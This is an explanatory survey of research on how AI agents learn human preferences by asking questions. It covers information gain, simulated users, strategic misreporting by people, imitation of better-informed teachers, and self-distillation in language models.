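Volume removal gives its highest score to a question that teaches the robot nothing. If the robot shows two identical clips, the person picks each with probability 0.5 under every hypothesis. Whichever she picks, Bayes' rule halves the weight of every hypothesis. Volume removal counts this as eliminating half the total weight, the highest possible score for a question with two options. But when the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the belief is the same as before. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical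 clips always maximise the volume-removal score. The method had worked in practice because the optimiser usually settled on another question before finding this one.

They recommend choosing questions by information gain instead. For a comparison, this is

H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say, and the second is how unsure she would be herself, given her preferences. Identical clips have an information gain of 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the possible preferences clearly favour one clip and half clearly favour the other, the information gain is close to 1.

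Suppose a speed loses 1 unit of value for every metre per second it differs from the person's ideal, and she chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1. If her ideal is 3 metres per second, she will answer correctly only 55% of the time when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, but 98% of the time when choosing between 2 and 8. Both questions test whether her ideal is below 5, so the robot can ask the easier one and still learn as much from a perfect answer.

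Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, participants also saw the behaviour each method had learned, and they preferred the behaviour learned using information gain. The groups were small, but each person compared both methods without knowing which had produced a question.

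Offering an "about equal" option also helped in simulation. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had it, and the robot learned faster.

Choosing questions one at a time is less risky when the robot maximizes information gain than when it maximizes the value of its decision. In the lake example, the second question becomes valuable only after the first, but on average, earlier answers don't increase how much the robot learns about preferences from a later one. Bıyık and colleagues use this to prove that a robot choosing one question at a time can get at least 95% as much information as it would from the best possible sequence, if it asks about three times as many questions as that sequence contains.

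However, information gain does not account for how the information will be used. A robot that never leaves the kitchen could ask many questions about its owner's feelings on icy paths. Information gain also measures the benefit of a question in bits, so to decide when to stop, a designer has to put a value in bits on a person's time. The value of a question avoids both problems because it measures everything by the worth of the final decision. A designer could use information gain to choose among questions that might affect the decision and the value of the decision to determine when to stop, with the program looking several questions ahead.

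### Asking by changing the situation

An agent can also learn by changing the person's situation and watching how she responds. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a person walking through a maze towards a target that only she knows. The agent helps by unlocking doors. It announces which doors it will open, she plans her route, and the agent infers the target's location from her route.

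If every route starts down the same corridor, the agent cannot tell from a person's first steps where she is going. The agent can open a door halfway along, which gives her a reason to turn off if her target is on that side. It can then choose the next set of doors to distinguish between the targets that remain possible. This works better when the agent has more control over her options. In Kleine Büning and colleagues' experiments, choosing situations this way led to much better estimates of the reward than repeatedly observing behavior in the same situation.

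The person never has to answer a question, but she may lose time while the agent learns, because an informative door could be on a slow route. The method also assumes that she knows what the agent will do before she plans. If she doesn't notice an open door, the agent may wrongly conclude that she had no reason to use it.

### Questions written by language models

The methods described so far choose from questions whose possible answers the designer has already described mathematically. A language model can write new questions and read free-form answers, which may reveal preferences the designer did not anticipate. For example, if a booking program asks "Is there anything that would ruin this trip?", the traveller might mention that she is bringing a cello.

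*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, a framework in which language models ask users about their preferences. It found initial evidence that these questions could sometimes capture preferences more accurately and with less effort than labelled examples, standard active learning or prompts written by the users. The models chose their questions through simple prompting, without explicitly calculating how uncertain they were. The paper suggested having a model write the questions and using a measure of uncertainty to help select them.

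A more recent system explicitly tracks its uncertainty, although it interprets conversations instead of choosing questions. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) uses recorded conversations in which two people divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person has a private ranking of the three goods, and a package of their first, second or third priority is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to them, respectively. There are only six possible rankings, so the system can assign a probability to each. After every turn, an 8-billion-parameter language model scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, and the system uses these scores to update the probabilities.

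Cui and Lin tested the system on 1,054 turns from 150 conversations. They used the Brier score, here the average squared error of the six probabilities, so lower is better. The system scored 0.085, compared with 0.139 for assigning equal probability to all six orders. A second model of the same size, trained to write out both the belief and the next move, scored 0.114. A much larger model prompted to reason about the other person scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities. However, its belief was estimated from only five sampled answers, which may have exaggerated its error.

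When the language model scored each remark separately instead of the whole conversation, the resulting beliefs were worse than equal probabilities. This is a problem for an agent that has to choose questions, because the value of a question depends on how much one answer should change the agent's beliefs. The model that wrote out its beliefs was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 72.5% when its most probable order was correct on only 51.8% of turns. An agent with this overconfidence would tend to stop asking too soon.

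The model also didn't reliably act on its beliefs. Cui and Lin examined 181 turns on which a decision could be checked. The order the model considered most probable was correct on 116 of these, but on 67 of those 116 the model made a different move from the one its belief implied. Asking a question doesn't help an agent that understands the answer but doesn't act on it.

### Practising on simulated users

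Designers can train a language model to ask questions by having it talk to another model that plays the user. The simulated user's instructions list preferences the agent cannot see, such as an aisle seat and no flights before nine. The agent asks questions, makes a recommendation, and receives a score for how well the recommendation fits those preferences. B-Pref's simulated teachers are similar, but they compare clips instead of holding conversations.

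The danger of using a simulated user is that it may be much easier to question than a real one. Its preferences are already written down, so it can say that a nonstop flight is worth exactly $80. It might even recite the whole list if the agent asks "What matters to you?". A real traveller might realise that she hates early flights only when the agent offers her one. She might also have no settled preference for the agent to discover.

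This can teach the agent bad habits. If simulated users always answer correctly, the agent in the morning-or-evening example learns that asking has a net value of 0.3. If real travellers answer the same question correctly only 60% of the time, their answers bring no benefit and asking has a net value of −0.1. The agent could also learn to rely on broad questions that work only because the simulated user has a list to read from. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, real people communicated their preferences better by making choices than by describing them, which suggests that the risk is serious.

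Adding random mistakes makes a simulated user more realistic only if real people make similar mistakes. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the users chose answers by the same formula that the robot used to select its questions, so they were wrong exactly as often as the formula predicted. The formula also predicted that some questions would be hard, but only the tests with human participants confirmed that people couldn't tell some of the clips apart.

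Recorded human conversations avoid invented answers, but the players in the camping negotiations, like those in the flight game, didn't have to work out what they wanted. Recordings also contain no answers to questions that nobody asked. Researchers can use them to test how well an agent interprets answers, but they need people to respond to the agent to find out whether it asks good questions. They could ask people and simulated users the same questions and compare how much the answers improve the final recommendation. Until a simulator has passed a test like this, an agent's success with it is weak evidence that the agent can question real users well.

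### When people have reasons to mislead

A traveller has no reason to mislead a program built only to help her. But Boutilier notes that a system might instead be built to profit its owner, and then a user may want to hide her preferences. If she tells a seller that she would pay up to $412 for a nonstop flight, the seller can charge her $412.

People can also have reasons to mislead an agent that serves a group. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the total reward of several people with different preferences. Suppose a program has to choose one hotel for three colleagues travelling together. Two value hotel A at 0.51 and hotel B at 0.49, while the third values A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher total, 1.98 against 1.02.

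If the program relies on colleagues to report these numbers, one of the first two can claim to value A at 1 and B at 0. The totals become 1.51 for A and 1.49 for B, so the program books A. That colleague gains 0.02, and the group loses 0.96. A program that treats every report as true therefore rewards the people who exaggerate most.

Asking only for each person's favourite removes the incentive when there are two hotels, but with three or more it can return. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose that people care much less about what they do while teaching the robot than about what it does afterwards, and that the robot's decisions involve no randomness. There are then only two ways to ensure that each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The robot can limit itself to two possible outcomes, or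 it can let one person decide.

Demonstrations can be misleading too. The researchers simulated two people teaching a robot to move around a grid, and a standard algorithm inferred a single reward function from both demonstrations. When the two had similar preferences, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly, but when the first person cared only about something the second didn't value, the second could do better overall with a misleading demonstration that pulled the robot towards her own preferences.

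People have less reason to mislead the robot if they have to live with the behaviour they demonstrate. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between three hotels, and one of them values the hotels at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two have voted for the second and third hotels. The program books the hotel with the most votes and breaks ties at random. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she has a reason to lie.

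Suppose the program learns her preference from where she stays on a solo trip. Choosing honestly is worth 0.5 to her on that trip and 1/3 on the group trip, or 0.83 in total. Lying is worth 0.4 on each trip, or 0.8 in total, so honesty is better for her. But if she valued the hotels at 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, lying would still be better for her, with a total of 0.88 against 0.79.

Fickinger and colleagues report that, with three voters and three options, one ninth of possible preferences give someone a reason to lie when announcing a choice but not when demonstrating it. A direct calculation for the hotel example gives a larger effect. If every way of dividing one point among the hotels is equally likely, a third of preferences can make lying worthwhile when people announce their choice, compared with a ninth when they demonstrate it.

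The more demonstrations the colleague gives, the more she loses by lying. Each time she stays at her second choice, she loses at least 0.1, and the most she can gain from the group trip is 0.5. The program goes by the hotel she chooses most often, so she has to lie on about half of her own trips to change its conclusion. After more than ten trips, she loses more by lying than she could gain. This calculation assumes only one group trip. If the program will book a hundred, she could gain a hundred times as much, and she may have to make more than a thousand trips of her own before she is sure to do better by being honest.

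Even when people choose honestly, the robot may learn too little from their choices. In the example with two hotels, two people choose A and one chooses B, which doesn't show that B has almost twice the total value. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people take turns and carrying out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so that she has to move on to her second choice and then her third. They show that if the robot also acts at random occasionally, people have an incentive to reveal their true rankings. The best possible total value is then at most on the order of √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, where M is the number of options. The robot still can't do as well as it could if it knew everyone's true values, because a person's ranking is the same whether she prefers A by 0.02 or by 1.

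## What goes wrong when an agent copies a better-informed teacher?

Copying a teacher who already knows the answers can't teach an agent to ask questions or otherwise gather information. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the right door scores 1 point, opening the wrong one loses 1, and looking behind the doors first loses 0.1. The teacher knows where the prize is, so it opens the right door without looking and scores 1. The agent doesn't know, so it should look first and score 0.9.

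But the teacher's demonstrations never include looking. The teacher opens the left door in half of them and the right door in the other half, and the agent can't see anything that distinguishes the two halves. An agent that copies the teacher as closely as possible opens a door at random and earns 0 on average.

### Why the copy learns an average

Call the hidden fact z (here, the location of the prize) and the agent's observation o. In the usual form of imitation, the agent assigns a probability q(a) to each action and pays a penalty of −log q(a) for whichever action the teacher took. If the teacher takes action a with probability π(a | o, z), the agent's average penalty after seeing o is

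−Σ p(a) log q(a), where p(a) = Σ P(z | o) π(a | o, z).

The first sum is over the actions and the second is over the possible values of z. The penalty is smallest when q equals p, so the best copy averages the teacher's behaviour over everything the agent can't see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and called the difference between the teacher's policy and the copy's policy the "imitation gap".

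In the door example, p is 0.5 for each door and 0 for looking. More demonstrations would only confirm these numbers, and an agent that looked would be penalized more.

The copy can even do worse than a sensible guess. If the prize is behind the left door 80% of the time, an agent that always opens the left door earns 0.6 on average. The copy opens the left door only 80% of the time, so it finds the prize with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and earns 0.36 on average.

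The loss grows when the agent has to make the same uninformed choice repeatedly. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead. A teacher that knows where the goal is takes 10 steps. Without this knowledge, the agent's best strategy is to pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so an agent that copies the teacher chooses a random direction at every step until it can see an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

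Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with teachers that could see different distances. Students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher could see exactly as far as they could. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther, though the teachers that could see farthest didn't always produce the worst students.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A copy can also misinterpret its own behaviour. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed a problem with a prize in one box and a frog in the other, much like the problem with the doors. They considered a sequence model, which learns to predict the next event in a record, as a language model does with text.

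The expert in the training data knew where the prize was, so "left" always meant that the prize was on the left. If the model sees the expert choose left, it should therefore use Bayes' rule to assign a probability of 1 to the prize being there. But when the model itself produces "left", it is only guessing, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A model that treats its own choice like the expert's will be certain of getting a prize that it has only an even chance of getting.

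The correct calculation leaves the model's own action out of the evidence about z and keeps what happened afterwards:

P(z | own action a, outcome) ∝ P(z) × P(outcome | z, a).

The mistaken calculation multiplies this by the probability that an expert who knew z would have chosen a. Ortega and colleagues describe the difference in causal terms. The hidden fact caused the expert's choice but not the model's, so the model can learn about that fact from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them.

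This mistake can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that this arm is better than any particular other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, the odds should fall by a factor of 3, but the model applies both factors and doubles them.

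The mistaken model settled on a bad arm in two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls. The corrected model tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each of its three runs.

Ortega and colleagues also imagine a fast-food chatbot that wrongly tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, but it gives the same answer when she asks again. Its first answer is now part of the text it is continuing, and in the training data, people who said what was on a menu usually knew.

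One proposed way to prevent this is to train the model on its own choices. The model makes a choice, and the expert then reveals what it would have chosen. Training moves the model's prediction towards the expert's choice, but the model's own choice stays in the history. Over many examples, the model learns that its past choices are not evidence about the hidden fact.

This method requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recordings aren't enough, because once the model goes left where the recorded expert went right, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with "left" may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem.

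The method also doesn't teach the model to look behind the doors, because the expert never would. The corrected model picks a location at random, weighted by how likely it believes each one is, and acts as the expert would if the prize were there. If it plays again with the prize in the same place, it will choose correctly from the second attempt onwards because it has learned from the result of the first.

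Ortega and colleagues expect the mistake to matter little for language models when the conversation contains plenty of information about the hidden facts. They were also writing about models trained to predict text. Developers now often add reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises text the model generated itself, so a model that trusts its own guesses too much can lose reward during training. The argument therefore applies less directly to today's chatbots than to a model that has only learned to imitate.

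### When extra information helps

Despite these failures, privileged information can be very useful. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the theory of learning using privileged information to a 2009 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist. In this setting, each training example includes extra information besides its input and correct answer.

For example, a program might learn to predict from a scan whether a tumour will grow. During training, each scan comes with a pathologist's report, but afterwards the program has only the scan. A report can show that a training case was unusual, so the program doesn't distort its general rule to fit that case.

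Averaging over hidden facts is harmless in prediction. If a scan is compatible with two equally likely outcomes, 50% is the correct forecast for each. But averaging causes problems when an agent uses those probabilities to choose randomly between two actions and ignores a better third one. Self-distillation, in which a language model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer, also uses privileged information.

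Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) report one of the clearest successes in robotics in *Learning by cheating*. They trained a teacher to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using a map with the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The teacher learned from about four hours of driving by a handwritten program. They then trained a student to copy the teacher using only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and simple directions such as "turn left".

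The two stages separate learning to act from learning to see. The teacher didn't have to interpret images, and the student had correct actions to match with its images. The teacher could also supply an action for any situation the student got into, and for every possible direction at once, whereas recordings covered only the routes the original program had driven.

The student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, which no earlier system had done. That benchmark counted a trip as successful if the car reached its destination in time, even if it hit something or ran a red light. On a stricter benchmark, where a serious collision counts as a failure, the student beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in dense traffic. In most conditions, it committed at most a tenth as many infractions as the previous leading system.

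This worked because the student could usually recover from camera images what the teacher got from the map. Sometimes the student needs a series of observations instead of a single image. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method that Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for four-legged robots, uses a policy trained in simulation with access to facts such as the friction of the ground and the weight the robot is carrying. A second network then learns to estimate a compressed version of these facts from the robot's recent movements. These movements carry information about friction, which the robot can't see, because its feet slip more on ice than on concrete.

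### What the student has to recover

Copying a better-informed teacher is safe if the student's observations determine what the teacher would do, even if they don't reveal everything the teacher knows. A car two streets away appears on the driving teacher's map but not in the student's camera, which doesn't matter if the teacher would drive the same way without it. In terms of the earlier formula, the teacher's action has to be the same for every z that fits what the student has seen, so that averaging over z gives that same action.

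A student can meet this condition almost all the time and still fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind one parked van in twenty. The teacher stops for her and drives past the other nineteen vans at full speed. Chen and colleagues trained their student to minimise the absolute error in the points the car should steer towards, and the prediction that minimises absolute error is the median. If all the vans look the same to the camera, the median is to drive on at full speed. A careful driver would slow down near every van, but the teacher never needs to.

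Whether the student can recover the missing information also depends on its own behaviour. The agent in the door example could find the prize for 0.1, but only by doing something the teacher never demonstrates. Someone deciding whether to use a privileged teacher should therefore consider what the student will see while copying that teacher, as well as what its sensors could detect.

Privileged information can be hard to recover even when it is recoverable in principle. In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) tried to replace a driving agent's privileged information with predictions from sensors. They found that the intended route and the places where the car had to stop were crucial to its success. But networks trained on existing datasets to reconstruct the view from above did not generalise to reinforcement learning, where the agent encountered situations unlike those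 in the data.

### Learning from rewards where copying fails

The simplest remedy is to give the student better sensors or a longer memory. Another is to let it learn from rewards as well as from the teacher. In the door example, an agent that tries looking will find that looking earns more reward than guessing. Engineers often train an agent by imitation first and then switch to reinforcement learning, but starting with imitation can make the reinforcement learning harder.

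Weihs and colleagues show this with a riskier set of doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 and opens with a long code that never changes. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. With four doors in total, an agent that copies the teacher picks among the last three at random and earns −2/3 on average. To do better, it has to abandon what it learned from the teacher and find the code.

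Their method, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the student imitates the teacher at each moment. It trains a second version of the student purely to imitate, then measures the difference d between the teacher's action probabilities and this imitator's. Imitation gets a weight of exp(−αd), where α is a constant set by the designer, and learning from rewards gets the rest. In the original two-door example, the teacher chooses one door with certainty and the imitator gives each door a probability of 1/2, so d is ln 2. With α = 4, imitation gets a weight of 1/16. Where the imitator matches the teacher exactly, d is 0 and imitation gets all the weight.

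In tests on the dangerous doors, pure imitation earned −0.59, and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning earned −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, the reward for never getting the code right. ADVISOR earned 1, the most an agent can expect without knowing which door gives 2.

The results in realistic simulated homes were less one-sided. When the task was to reach a given location, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, it succeeded 29.9% of the time, slightly less than reinforcement learning's 31.6%, though it had learned much faster. ADVISOR also needs a reward signal, which the designer may not have. Most of the tests involved navigation, where a program that computes the shortest path can easily serve as the teacher.

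### Training the teacher to be easier to copy

Designers can also change the teacher. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025) train the teacher and student together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward when the student can't match its actions. Suppose the penalty in the door example is λ times the difference d. A teacher that opens a door using hidden knowledge loses 0.69λ. Once the student has learned to copy looking, a teacher that looks first gets no penalty, because the student can see the prize too. Looking lowers the teacher's reward by 0.1, so the teacher does better by looking if λ is greater than about 0.14.

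Calculating the penalty directly would be slow because it requires generating a camera image for every moment of the teacher's training. Messikommer and colleagues instead train another network to predict the student's action from the teacher's information. They also adjust the teacher's network directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. All the networks share their final layers.

In one experiment, a maze contained a safe path surrounded by lava. The teacher could tell the path from the lava, but the student couldn't. An ordinary teacher took the path, and its students failed to follow it. A teacher trained with the penalty walked around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

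The researchers also trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly between pillars. The teacher knew the distance to every pillar, while the student had a camera that might be pointing the wrong way. All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students that just copied recordings of a teacher succeeded 5% of the time. When the teacher also labelled situations the student had got into, the success rate rose only to 8%. A method related to RMA reached 35%. With Messikommer and colleagues' full method, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the student succeeded 46% of the time.

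Changing the teacher accounted for less than half of that gain, since a version with the same shared layers, but in which the student didn't influence the teacher, already reached 38%. Each average comes from only three training runs. In a third task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. The student's success rate rose from 61% to 88%, but it ranged from 77% to 95% with other weights on the penalty.

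This approach works only if the designer can retrain the teacher. That is easy when the teacher is a program in a simulator, but much harder when the teacher is a human expert who doesn't notice which of her decisions depend on things the agent can't see.

### An oracle and a Bayesian teacher

Another option is a teacher that starts with no more information than the student. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares such a teacher with a fully informed one in a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight game.

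A language model acts as a booking assistant for one of 624 simulated users. Each user has a strong or weak preference, or none, about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, and the user says which one she prefers. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without feedback. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

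The oracle teacher knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight she will choose. The Bayesian teacher starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and updates with Bayes' rule after each choice. It guesses correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. No assistant could do better on average with the same information.

Qiu and colleagues recorded 10 conversations per user with each teacher, then trained three fairly small language models to reproduce the teacher's side. They also tested the trained models on hotels, which have different features, and on real products from a shopping website. The table gives each model's accuracy after five rounds.

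| Task | Model | Untrained | Oracle teacher | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

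The untrained models barely improved between the first round and the last. Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that these models often default to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Larger untrained models did a little better. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%, and people playing the assistant averaged 47% on a subset of the users.

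The Bayesian teacher produced the better student in all nine comparisons, although the difference for Qwen on web shopping was not statistically significant. The transfer to shopping is the most useful result, because an exact Bayesian teacher would be hard to write for such varied products. Training directly on shopping conversations still gave higher accuracy, at 81% to 84%.

The imitation gap does not explain the oracle's poor results, because this task has no equivalent of looking behind the doors. The model only has to predict which flight the user will choose, and an average over the possible users is what it needs for that. Suppose that, among users who fit the choices so far, 60% would pick flight A, 30% B and 10% C. A model that learned these proportions from the oracle would recommend A, since Qiu and colleagues always used the model's most probable answer. The Bayesian teacher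 would also recommend A.

A more likely explanation is that the Bayesian teacher's examples are easier to learn from. In this case, they would all show A, while 40% of the oracle's examples would show a flight that the model could not predict. Training on more examples should then help a model learn despite the oracle's inconsistency, but Qiu and colleagues tried this and found no significant improvement, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

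They ruled out the possibility that wrong answers in themselves improve training. When they replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian teacher's error rate, Gemma's accuracy was only 45%. The teacher's initial beliefs mattered less. Gemma reached 71% with a Bayesian teacher that started from Gemma's own assumptions about users, and 66% with one that started from the opposite assumptions.

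Training must have taught Gemma to apply users' preferences as well as infer them, because the untrained model's recommendations were right only 38% of the time even when the researchers gave it an accurate description of what the user probably wanted. Qwen's recommendations improved a lot after training with the Bayesian teacher, but it still answered direct questions about the user's preferences poorly. Qiu and colleagues did not train any larger models or any designed to reason in words before answering, so the Bayesian teacher's advantage might be smaller for those.

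A further test used the choices of 500 people, who first rated their own preferences and then chose flights. Only about 60% of their choices matched the preferences they had stated. The trained models and the Bayesian teacher were less accurate than they had been with simulated users. The untrained models were more accurate than they had been with simulated users, because most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The models trained by the Bayesian teacher did improve, and they consistently beat those trained by the oracle.

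The students also did better with real people than their Bayesian teacher did. The teacher treats each choice as a hard constraint, as a program with an infinite β would, while the students had learned only a more forgiving approximation. In simulations with Gemma, the student outperformed its teacher when users made 10% to 60% of their choices against their own preferences.

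## What happens when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer?

In self-distillation, the teacher and student start with the same abilities, so whatever the student learns must come from the extra information the teacher has seen, such as a worked solution. In January 2026, one version of the method opened a field in which Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works.

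The method can improve a model with far less generated text than reinforcement learning needs. But the model also picks up habits that make sense only when the solution is already known, and these can make it worse at problems it has to solve alone.

### Scoring an attempt token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The Qwen3 models that many of these studies use have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

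Suppose the student has to calculate 17 × 24 and writes "17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 58 = 398". The only mistake in the working is 58, which should be 68. In the method introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the teacher then gets the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It reads the student's attempt, without writing anything itself, and calculates the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

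Say that just before the mistake, the student gives 58 a probability of 0.6 and 68 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

where p_T is the teacher's distribution, p_S is the student's, and the sum covers every token v. Here it equals 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.55. Where the two copies agree exactly, it is 0.

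The loss is the average divergence over the whole attempt. If x is the problem, s the solution, y the student's attempt and y_<n the part of it before position n, then

loss = average over n of KL(p_T(· | x, s, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n)).

Reducing this loss makes 68 more likely and 58 less likely, and barely changes the steps that both copies agree on.

With the two distributions in the order shown here, the loss penalizes the student most for giving a low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse order penalizes it most for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. When Zhao and colleagues trained their smallest model for 50 steps, its accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 36.7% to 43.9% with the order shown and only to 37.5% with the reverse.

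They also had to cap how much any one token could add to the loss. The copies' predictions often differed more on stylistic words, such as those that connect one step to the next, than on numbers and operators. Without the cap, stylistic words dominated the training and performance collapsed.

### One reward or thousands of scores

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two out of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for tokens in the right attempts and −0.25 for tokens in the wrong ones.

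Every token in the student's attempt at 17 × 24 would get −0.25, including the correct 340. If all eight attempts are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, this happened in more than half of GRPO's batches within 100 steps.

Self-distillation instead gives each token its own score. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show that their version is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which a token's advantage is

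log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

With the earlier numbers, 58 gets log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8 and 68 gets log(0.9/0.4) = 0.8, even though the student never wrote 68. So a single wrong attempt shows both where the mistake is and what should replace it.

Hübotter and colleagues' teacher doesn't need a reference solution. When a program fails, the teacher sees the error message, which might report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the teacher sees that too. The feedback comes partly from the model and partly from the computer that ran the code.

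### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with solutions. The table shows their average accuracy on three competitions.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GRPO, best point | Self-distillation, best point | Self-distillation, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
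| 8 billion | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

Self-distillation clearly beat the other method only with the smallest model. The best scores overstate how well both methods perform, because they are the highest test scores seen during training. After 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model had lost almost all of its gain.

Self-distillation generated much less text than GRPO at every size. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. This doesn't reduce computing time by the same proportion. Robert and Qader cite a comparison in which one step of self-distillation took 20.6 seconds and one step of GRPO took 11.2.

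The tests are also small. One of these competitions, AIME, has only thirty questions a year, so each question is worth more than three percentage points. Robert and Qader cite evidence that two runs of the same model can differ by up to fifteen points. Zhao and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the scores of twelve answers to each question. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) also supports the result for the smallest model. They trained the same model and measured 38.6% before training, 40.5% with GRPO and 42.8% with self-distillation.

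Hübotter and colleagues got a larger gain on 131 recent programming-contest questions. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The method reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Both the error messages and the detailed scores contributed. When the researchers averaged each attempt's scores into a single number, the method still beat GRPO, but by less.

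Error messages are especially useful when the model has never solved the problem. A reward of 0 after every attempt shows only that the model is still failing, while an error message can change from one attempt to the next. On programming questions that the untrained model almost never solved, a model updated after each failure found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

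*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use tools to plan trips or serve customers. A stronger model had already completed the training tasks. Companies often hide their models' reasoning, so the researchers gave the teacher only the stronger model's actions, such as looking up a customer by name.

They tested two methods. In the first, the student acts and receives the task's reward minus a penalty for differing from the informed teacher. In the second, π-Distill, the teacher acts with the extra information, and training can improve the teacher, the student or both. The teacher and student share one set of weights, so improving one also changes the other. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on new tasks.

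| Training | Trip planning | Retail customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
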